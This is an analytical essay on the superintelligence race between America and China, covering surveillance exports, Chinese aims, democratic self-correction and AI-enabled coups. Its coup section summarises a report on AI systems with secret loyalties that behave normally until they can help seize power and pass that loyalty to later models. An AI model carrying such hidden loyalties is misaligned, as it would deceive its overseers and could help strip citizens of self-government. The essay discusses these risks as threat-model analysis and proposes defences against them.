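China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to a summary of ASPI's report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025). In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei supplying about 50, and American companies supplied 32.

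Feldstein also found that 51 percent of advanced democracies used such systems, compared with 37 percent of the most closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more cameras, and police in every kind of state want to catch criminals, so buying these systems is by itself weak evidence of what a government intends.

The pattern of Chinese sales is more worrying. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Like Chinese police, they were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse around the same time.

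That does not prove that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who has already decided to crack down will naturally buy tools for it, and might have found other ways to do it. But if the imports made no difference, it would be odd for governments to seek them out just when people were protesting.

Reports from individual countries describe both abuse and disappointing results. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees in Uganda had helped the security services break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. The police then stopped his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. Huawei denied the story. In Kenya, the company claimed that its cameras cut crime by 46 percent in 2015 in the areas they covered, but Kenyan police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Cameras are of little use without officers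 who can respond to the footage, and a poor autocracy may have neither enough officers nor the records that made Xinjiang's platform work.

Companies from democracies have sold to the same customers. The American company Thermo Fisher supplied Xinjiang's police with some of their DNA sequencers while the region was collecting samples from all residents between the ages of 12 and 65. It said in 2019 that it would stop selling them there. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM and other American companies had helped design and equip China's police surveillance systems over many years. The German company Bosch, which appears in the data in *AI-tocracy*, sold security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China.

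Israel dominates another part of the market, commercial spyware and tools for extracting data from phones. Feldstein and Brian Kot reported in 2023 that at least 74 governments had bought such products, and that 56 of them had bought from firms based in Israel or connected with it. Autocracies made up 44 of the 74. A democratic lead in AI would not by itself keep tools of repression away from autocrats, since companies in democracies have been willing to sell them and their governments have often allowed the sales.

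### Has any of this made the regime harder to remove?

China's government was very secure before it had any of these tools. The Communist Party had ruled for 64 years by 2013, when the contract data in *AI-tocracy* begin. It had survived a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in 1989 it crushed nationwide protests with soldiers and tanks. Researchers have measured a smaller gain from AI, which lets an already strong state stop more protests while hiring fewer police and spending less on keeping people content.

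No study shows that AI has made China's regime or any other permanent, and none could do so yet. The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* cover seven years, half as long as a typical autocratic regime lasts. The research also concerns ordinary citizens, whereas most dictators who lose power by force lose it to their own colleagues.

There is less evidence on whether AI can control those colleagues, but one case is suggestive. From 2012, Chinese researchers and party investigators developed a system called Zero Trust, which searched government databases for signs of corruption, such as unexplained property purchases or unusual bank transfers. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that the system had caught 8,721 officials in trials covering about 1 percent of the country. By then, many local governments had switched it off, partly because officials were uncomfortable with it.

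## Does China's record predict what it would do with superintelligent AI?

Forecasts of what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with superintelligence usually combine three guesses. The first is that a party that represses people now would control them completely if it could. The second is that a government that represses its own people would also try to dominate foreigners. The third is that whoever rules China when the technology arrives will resemble Xi Jinping and his colleagues. The first guess alone would be a reason to fear for people in China, but not for people in other countries.

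### From partial to total control

Xinjiang is the best evidence that the party would go further if it could. Where it felt threatened and had the means, it locked up more than a tenth of the adult minority population in at least one county. It has also controlled private life without advanced technology. From 1980 to 2015 most urban couples could have only one child, and officials enforced the rule with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions.

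On the other hand, the party gave up a great deal of control after Mao. Most Chinese people can now choose their own jobs and clothes and take holidays abroad. The party loosened its grip partly because control was expensive, and its AI policy has followed a similar pattern. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how advanced China's leaders thought the country's technology was and how well the economy was doing. In 2023, for example, when China was behind America in AI and its economy was weak, regulators softened their draft rules for chatbots.

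Superintelligence would remove both of the party's reasons for loosening control, because China would be ahead and its economy would depend less on free and willing workers. The party's moderation since Mao is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it gave up almost nothing by tightening control.

The Chinese Communist Party may not want total control for its own sake. Many scholars think its main aim is to stay in power, which gives it a reason to remove every possible threat but not to manage people's hobbies. China's record supports a forecast of permanent autocracy better than one of permanent totalitarianism.

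### Does repression at home lead to aggression abroad?

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people and does not show that it threatens anyone else. He notes that Amodei expects Chinese people to suffer most from the party's AI. Robinson would instead judge countries by how aggressive they are, and by that test he considers the United States much more dangerous than China. He cites Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force.

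Some very repressive rulers have left their neighbours alone. Francisco Franco executed tens of thousands of opponents after winning Spain's civil war, but he mostly kept Spain out of the Second World War. Enver Hoxha sealed Albania off from the world.

On average, however, states that repress their own people are also more aggressive abroad. The law professor William Burke-White examined aggressive uses of force after the Cold War and suggested that they correlate with repression at home. Caprioli and Trumbore's *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (2006) found that a state's human rights record predicts violence between states even after accounting for whether the state is a democracy, according to *The Constructivist Peace*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva.

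*Repression and international conflict*, a University of Texas dissertation, used worldwide data on torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary arrests. It found that repressive states were more likely to start a conflict the following year, even after accounting for type of government, civil war and military strength. It argues that repression also sends a signal to foreigners, which strengthens the leader's position in a dispute. Other states hardly ever attacked the most repressive states.

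These studies support Robinson on one point, since how a government treats people seems to matter apart from whether they can vote. But China also does badly on that measure, so judging it by how it treats people instead of by voting rights doesn't clear it.

The studies give the argument only limited support. Suppose a state with a good record starts a conflict in 2 percent of years and a repressive one in 4 percent. The repressive state starts conflicts twice as often, but still starts none in 96 years out of 100. Many of the conflicts in such data are also threats or border clashes, which provide little evidence of whether a government would try to rule the world.

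### What does Beijing say it wants?

China's leaders say openly that they may use force to take Taiwan. A 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" if the island secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and in 2022 Xi told a party congress that China would never promise to renounce force. They are vaguer about their aims in the rest of the world. In 2017 Xi said that by the middle of the century China would be a global leader in national strength and influence, which could mean one of several leading countries or the dominant one.

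Several American scholars and officials think China wants to dominate at least Asia. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* that the Chinese Communist Party has a long-term plan to replace the United States as world leader. Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, thinks it wants to replace America as the leading economic and technological power and the dominant power in East Asia. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley believe China wants to rewrite the rules of the global order. Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official under President Trump, warns that after Taiwan it could turn to the Philippines or Vietnam. Stephen Walt expects it to seek dominance in Asia. If Walt is right and China goes no further, its neighbours have a great deal to fear, but the result would not be a global dictatorship.

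The political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan disagree with nearly all of this in *What Does China Want?* (2025). They used computer analysis to study 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, tracking the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China mainly wants to keep its regime stable, protect its borders and trade with the world. They found that most of its claims concern Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, and that nearly all of its main concerns go back at least to the nineteenth century. Iain Johnston of Harvard had earlier made a related case in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, finding that China's behaviour was in some respects more supportive of the existing order than its critics allowed.

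Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026) collects four letters replying to Kang and colleagues, printed in the journal that published their article. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall pointed out that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses to attack it. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones objected that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had already responded to this objection in their article, noting that China teaches the same message in its primary schools, so it is at least what the party wants its own people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending their article, adds that a government that has taught its citizens to expect peace will suffer politically if it breaks that promise.

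China's leaders may face little backlash at home for going back on their public statements, because the government controls the press. One reader of the newsletter observed that rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate others. Imperial Japan described its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. China could publish much the same speeches whether or not it planned to dominate Asia, so its actions are better evidence.

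### Hong Kong, critics abroad and foreign wars

In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would not change for 50 years after it took over the city in 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty no longer had any practical significance. Beijing broke the promise less than halfway through the 50 years. After huge protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law in 2020, and in 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. This is good evidence about how far to trust a long-term promise that nobody can enforce, such as a pledge by a Chinese government with superintelligence to leave other countries alone. It is weak evidence that the Chinese Communist Party wants to conquer other countries, because Hong Kong was already Chinese territory.

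The party also pursues its critics abroad. In 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who published gossipy books about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand and later turned up in Chinese custody. A Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020. Since 2023 Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of a million Hong Kong dollars, about $128,000, for activists living in countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia.

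These operations are meant to protect the party's rule at home, but they reach people far outside China. A party with much better AI could watch every prominent critic in the world and threaten their relatives or employers. Foreigners could lose much of their freedom to criticise China even if China never governed their countries. This is a more plausible extension of the party's present conduct than world conquest, because it would use the same methods for the same purpose on a larger scale.

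China has a comparatively good record on war. It invaded Vietnam in February 1979, withdrew after about a month, and has not fought a full-scale war since. It has still used force on a smaller scale. Its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a 1988 clash over a reef in the South China Sea, and a 2020 fight on the Himalayan border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually by compromise.

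It is hard to know how much of this restraint was voluntary, because a stronger United States had troops and ships nearby throughout. But weakness has not always held China back. It fought American forces in Korea in 1950, when it was far poorer than it is now.

### Would more power change its conduct?

Kang and colleagues stress that China's claims have stayed the same while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. According to one of the published replies, even if the goals are unchanged, Beijing's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown".

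China's aims can stay the same and still become much more threatening to its neighbours as its power grows. In 1947, before the Communists took power, the Chinese government published a map claiming most of the South China Sea. China built large artificial islands there, with runways for military aircraft, only after about 2013, when it had the ships and dredgers to do so. Kang and colleagues point out that other countries in the region have also built up and militarised islets, but none of them could do it on China's scale.

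Superintelligence would be a much greater change than anything since 2000. China has grown richer while facing a rival at least as strong as itself, so nobody has seen how the party behaves when no other state can resist it. That it made no new claims in the past is therefore limited reassurance.

Dictators who escaped every check at home offer another comparison. Saddam Hussein purged his party in July 1979 and invaded Iran fourteen months later. After his Great Terror, Stalin took territory from six neighbouring countries in 1939 and 1940. These examples are famous partly because they ended badly, and they leave out cautious dictators like Franco. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships systematically in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) and found that regimes dominated by one man were more likely to start conflicts, while civilian regimes whose elites could hold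 their leader to account were about as peaceful as democracies.

Her finding suggests that China would be much less dangerous to foreigners under a committee than under one man. Xi has already moved some way towards one-man rule, and AI that obeyed only him could complete the shift. In 2018 he had the constitution changed to remove the limit on presidential terms, and he has since purged many of the country's top generals.

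Fravel argues that Chinese leaders compromised in border disputes when they faced unrest at home and needed neighbours to help them deal with it, or at least not to make it worse. If AI ended the threat of unrest, they would lose one of their main reasons for compromise. This is the best evidence that lock-in at home could make China more dangerous abroad, even if its leaders' goals stayed the same.

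### Who will be in charge?

Xi, who turned 73 in June 2026, will probably still be in power if powerful AI arrives within the next few years, as Amodei expects. In that case, his record is the right one to study. If it arrives in 2040, he will be 87, or no longer alive, and someone else will probably decide how China uses it.

The party's history shows how hard it is to predict what its future leaders will want. A forecaster in 1975 who judged China by Mao would have missed the market economy, the opening to foreign trade and the party's retreat from private life that followed within a decade. Some aims do survive a change of leader. If Kang and colleagues are right that China's claim to Taiwan is older than the party, Xi's successor will probably share it. But they don't argue that Xi's personal control of the party is a similarly lasting aim, and his successor might keep or abandon it.

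The argument therefore relies on early AI twice, since today's export controls also matter less if the technology comes late.

### What is China trying to do with AI?

China's main AI policy, AI+, aims to get AI into nearly everything. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. VandeHei (2026) says in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want AI adopted throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Puel (2026) says in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. Widespread adoption also carries risks for the party. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment notes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China may be the first country to face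 the effects of AI on jobs.

It is less clear whether China's leaders are seeking superintelligence. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that its policymakers are running several races at once, chiefly for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines such as robots. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that Xi cares about AI more than any other technology but sees it as something that improves many industries. Americans, by contrast, interpret every development by asking whether human-level AI is close, Sheehan said.

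Chinese companies are more ambitious about AI than their government. The economist Martin Chorzempa pointed out to Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say they are aiming for human-level AI, and that other Chinese companies have told investors they want AI to improve itself. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese researchers tend to expect progress through robots learning from the physical world, which fits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

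This is reasonable evidence that Beijing does not currently plan to use superintelligence to dominate the world. But governments can change their plans quickly. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic project until August 1945, when Stalin made it a top priority within two weeks of Hiroshima. A dramatic demonstration of what American AI could do might have a similar effect in Beijing.

### China's proposals for the world

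At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for open development, safe and controllable AI, respect among civilisations, and better global governance. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the website of the party's main theoretical journal, describes how to build a fair system of AI governance along these lines. China would share computing power and training with poorer countries, work through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. The article also says that AI should always remain under human control, that each state should be free to choose rules that suit its own conditions, and that no state should put its own security above that of others.

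The last two principles would help protect weaker countries from a dominant power, including China if it became one. But the freedom to choose would also protect every government's right to use AI on its own citizens as it liked, and nothing in the proposals would prevent a repeat of the repression in Xinjiang. The proposals would benefit foreign rulers far more than their citizens, and they fit the view that the party cares most about its own survival.

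China's domestic rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and much of their purpose is to control what people see. It has no comprehensive AI law, though the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. Official language about more extreme dangers has become much stronger. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi about why the whole world is watching superintelligence. In November Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the challenges facing global AI governance, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

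Sheehan called the journal's warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, according to jacquesthibs, who cautions that it may not signal a change of policy. A party that takes loss of control seriously might be more careful with superintelligence than its critics expect. But its fear of uncontrolled AI doesn't suggest it would refrain from using controlled AI for repression, because a ruler who wants to stay in power also has reason to fear AI that disobeys him.

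### How an American lead looks from China

Chinese reactions to American calls for an AI slowdown in 2026 show how the democratic-lead argument sounds in China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) compares the reactions to two sets of proposals. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Some Chinese media covered this, but the government made no official statement.

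Amodei's September essay combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China. Within days, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the nationalist state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Another state newspaper, *China Daily*, criticised Americans for treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The contrast with the response to the summer proposals suggests that Beijing objected mainly to Amodei's plan for China, though those proposals were also less prominent.

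Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more doubt than hostility. Many people questioned Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown was practical, and some influential policy experts privately showed interest in the idea. In public, senior figures still generally oppose a slowdown. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their designed limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

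Some Chinese engineers fear an American AI monopoly as much as Amodei fears a Chinese one. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in China. Liu imagined a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI and everyone else made do with weak versions. He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent this, and wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He works at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He said he would rather not be in the AI race, but other companies would carry on without him.

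The fear behind the comparison with Hitler has a basis, though the comparison is absurd. In June the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos, so Chinese officials knew that their rival had a powerful hacking tool they could not use or examine. The Next Web noted the irony that the system China feared most was a closed American one. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that selling chips to China would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to openDemocracy, this reminded Chinese readers of the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept trade that included opium.

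Zhang also describes explaining Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who has long worked around AI. The acquaintance found the argument that democracies must dominate AI because they are democracies so simple that he could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot and overlook how sincerely many Americans hold these beliefs.

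Robinson argues that Amodei ignores the *security dilemma*, in which one country's defensive steps look to another like preparations for attack, so the other arms itself too. China's reactions fit this pattern. They also make its future behaviour harder to predict from its past, because a government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control over it may take risks that it has never taken.

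### Is uncertainty enough?

Aschenbrenner's fallback argument is that even a modest chance of abuse is reason enough to deny China a decisive advantage when a mistake would be permanent. The same reasoning applies to any state or company that could overpower everyone else.

A Danish minister who has heard an American president threaten to seize Greenland has grounds to worry about American superintelligence. An official in Brazil can't be sure what either Washington or Beijing would do. If uncertainty were the only consideration, both officials should want nobody to have a decisive advantage.

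Anyone who favours an American lead must also show that America is less likely than China to abuse a decisive advantage. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that China would use one to impose permanent rule, and a 10 percent chance that America would. An American lead would then be preferable, even though both numbers are guesses. If the chances are equal, uncertainty gives no reason to prefer either country. An appeal to uncertainty therefore can't replace evidence about how the two governments behave.

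It also matters whether trying to win makes it more likely that somebody gains such power. Suppose that America and China each have a 20 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that otherwise nobody does. With the same guesses about abuse, the risk of permanent rule is 8 percent. If an all-out effort raised America's chance to 60 percent and left China's at 20, the risk would rise to 12 percent, even though America would be three times as likely as China to win.

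The two governments differ most clearly in how they treat their own citizens, but Robinson thinks foreigners can learn little from this about how they would be treated. They could learn a good deal if the winner meant to govern them, because a party that interns its own citizens is unlikely to be gentler with conquered ones. America's better treatment of its citizens is less reassuring, because it depends partly on their ability to vote the government out, which foreigners under its power would not have.

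## Are democracies better placed to correct their mistakes after winning?

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He trusts "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption" more than he trusts American values. If a democracy won, its citizens could notice a mistake and elect someone else, whereas nobody could change the CCP's idea of a good society if it won and that idea was wrong.

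He quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1919 that time had "upset many fighting faiths". Holmes was defending a group of Russian immigrants who faced up to twenty years in prison for leaflets criticising American policy. His colleagues outvoted him by seven to two. The Court did not adopt a similarly broad protection of free speech until 1969, long after the government had deported the immigrants.

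### Popper's test of a government

The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in exile during the Second World War. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, and should have asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He called a government a democracy if people could remove it without bloodshed, for example by an election, and a tyranny if they could remove it only by revolution. Elections matter because a majority that chose wrongly can change its mind at the next one.

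Popper thought about science in much the same way. Scientists can never prove a theory conclusively, but they can test it and drop it if it fails. A government's policy is also a guess, so a society needs some way to see when it fails.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch judges institutions by how easily they let people detect a bad ruler or policy and remove it peacefully. He prefers voting systems like Britain's, in which one party usually wins outright, to proportional representation, because he thinks coalitions often adopt compromises that none of their members believes in, so nobody learns much when the policy fails. Many political scientists disagree with him about voting systems. His broader principle is that people must not destroy the means of correcting mistakes, and he suggests that the rest of morality might follow from it. A permanent winner of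 any kind would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

### How well do democracies correct themselves?

Some of the best-known evidence is about famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but if they face elections and a free press, they may lose office when other people starve. They also learn from newspapers where food is running short. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence in 1947. In China, the famine under Mao from 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions. Local officials had competed to report record harvests, and Sen writes that at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

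Sen also found that democracy was much less effective at preventing ordinary hunger. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had so many more deaths from poverty and poor health care than China that the excess surpassed the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. Indian journalists and voters reacted to sudden starvation but tolerated malnutrition that killed people slowly. Journalists and voters in a democracy might overlook a gradual loss of freedom in the same way.

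Economic growth provides further evidence. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy made a country about 20 percent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Earlier researchers had found little effect, which is hard to measure because countries often become democratic after a slump, when some recovery is likely anyway.

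Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested something closer to Popper's idea in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They looked at 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after a democratic leader did. This suggests that growth depends less on the leader in a democracy than in an autocracy.

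Elections have also removed governments that were weakening democracy itself. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes recent cases in Brazil, Poland and Botswana. In Botswana, voters ended nearly six decades of rule by one party. Mauritius had already stopped being a democracy by V-Dem's measure when its voters threw out a government that had censored the press and tapped phones, and it is now a democracy again. But Poland has not recovered its 2015 score, because the new government has struggled to undo some of what the old one did. V-Dem counts 18 countries becoming more democratic and 44 becoming less so.

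The United States midterm elections of November 2026 are a recent test. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and will take control in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and withhold funding. They will still need two-thirds of both houses to pass a law over the president's veto, and two-thirds of the Senate to remove him. Voters cannot replace him until the 2028 election. Even by defeating the president's party heavily, then, voters could correct only part of the government, two years after electing him.

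### Mistakes that lasted

Some democratic mistakes have lasted for generations. The US Constitution permitted slavery for more than seventy years, and ending it took a civil war that killed over 600,000 people. From about 1890 the southern states took the vote away from most of their Black citizens, who did not get it back until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Nord and colleagues write that most analysts date real American democracy from that year. In Switzerland, women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The change had to be approved in a referendum open only to men, and two-thirds of those voting had rejected it in 1959.

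In these cases the people who suffered from the mistake could not vote to correct it. In others, the mistake destroys the means of correcting it. German voters made the Nazis the largest party in parliament in 1932, and within six months of becoming chancellor Hitler had banned all the others. Popper concluded that a democracy may have to defend itself against people who would use democracy to end it.

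Foreigners are the largest group without a vote. Britain was a democracy in 1943, but Bengalis could not vote for the parliament that governed them, and Churchill's cabinet repeatedly refused or cut requests to ship them grain. American voters eventually turned against the Vietnam War, but the political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that their support fell as American casualties rose. About 58,000 Americans died, compared with well over a million Vietnamese. If robots did the fighting, voters would have even less reason to notice the harm a war did to people on the other side.

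This is a serious problem for the claim that the world would be safe under a democratic winner. Nord and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion people live in democracies and 6 billion in autocracies. If democracies gained a decisive advantage tomorrow, about three-quarters of humanity would be subject to the winning governments but unable to vote them out. Those governments might treat them far better than the CCP would, but that would depend on the winners' goodwill, and Aschenbrenner wanted a more reliable safeguard.

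### Does democracy depend on needing people?

All of this evidence comes from a time when governments needed their citizens to work and to fight. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, asked in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether democracy would last if that changed. Most states in history have had unelected rulers, and democracies in which most adults can vote have been common for only about a century. They spread as countries industrialized. Factories needed literate workers, who lived close together and could strike, and large armies needed conscripts. Sharing power with these people was often safer for rulers than fighting them. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that depended on mass conscription and women in munitions factories.

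If machines did most of the work and the fighting, ordinary people would lose this bargaining power. The rich would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters would have no wages and would want a share of the income from machines. Garfinkel thought widespread automation might therefore return the world to its older pattern.

Oil gives some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's labour. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power, partly because they can fund themselves without taxing anyone and so have less reason to listen to the public. Norway, an important exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since the United States would also be a long-established democracy when superintelligence arrived.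 But Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers, whereas a government with superintelligence might not.

Garfinkel's explanation of democracy is also incomplete. Prussia and tsarist Russia conscripted huge armies without becoming democratic. India became a democracy when most of its people were poor, rural and illiterate. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Ideas and institutions evidently matter too, and they might outlast the conditions that helped produce them. Nobody knows for how long, because no country has experienced anything like full automation.

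Elections may also be too slow to correct mistakes. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, a president who took office just as superintelligence arrived would gain at least forty years' worth of new weapons before the next presidential election.

### Seizing power without an army's consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a quicker way to lose a democracy, which is a coup that uses AI in place of people who might refuse to take part. Rich democracies have hardly ever fallen to coups, partly because a coup needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and within about three hours enough lawmakers had got into the building to vote the order down. Military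 AI that followed orders without reluctance might have kept them out.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that could make a coup much easier. One is that a head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. This might not look like a plot, because armies have ordinary reasons to automate, and a system that always obeys the top of the chain of command would be loyal enough.

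AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy agency could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them seize power. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the government might install these models throughout its armed forces without knowing about the loyalty.

The remaining risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could then plan a coup with the equivalent of millions of expert staff, none of whom would leak the plan. This is a particular danger for the democratic-lead strategy because Aschenbrenner and others want to keep the best systems secret from China, which would also keep them secret from courts, legislators and the public.

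To reduce these risks, the report proposes that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and that governments require military AI to obey the law rather than one person. It also says that independent auditors should search models for hidden loyalties, and that companies should protect their systems from tampering and tell outsiders what their strongest models can do. Several institutions should have access to the best AI, and armed forces should buy from several suppliers so that a single hidden flaw could not compromise all their weapons.

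The difficulty is that presidents and company bosses would have to approve most of these limits on themselves. They have more reason to do so now, while none of them can be sure who could carry out a coup, than they will once one of them is clearly ahead.

### The government Amodei fears second most

Amodei takes this danger more seriously than most supporters of a democratic lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, political power and history of repression. The CCP comes first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body. American law restricts searches and mostly bars the army from policing the country, but he thinks a government could get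 around such limits because AI tools take so few people to run. He adds that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

His ranking depends partly on who has the best AI, and his policies are meant to give it to the democracies. If the policies succeed, the democracies, which he fears second most, will become much more powerful than when he made the list.

He did not say which democracies he meant, but V-Dem's latest rating of the United States is alarming. V-Dem's "liberal democracy" index scores countries from 0 to 1 on elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive.

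| Measure | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US liberal democracy score | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 |
| US world rank | 20th (2024) | 51st |
| Limits that Congress places on the president | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Limits that courts place on the president | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |

The Pew Research Center notes that V-Dem has downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral one, meaning that its elections still work but its other protections are weaker. According to Nord and colleagues, this was the largest one-year fall in American history. It took Viktor Orbán more than four years to do comparable damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

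These scores are the judgements of experts, who may share political views or react to alarming news. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at facts that are easier to count, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. V-Dem's defenders reply that modern autocrats often weaken courts and newspapers without changing these measures. The American midterms are consistent with both views. The president's party lost badly, as happens in a working democracy, and V-Dem had said all along that American elections were still sound.

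### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who may limit a democracy's use of AI reached the courts. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

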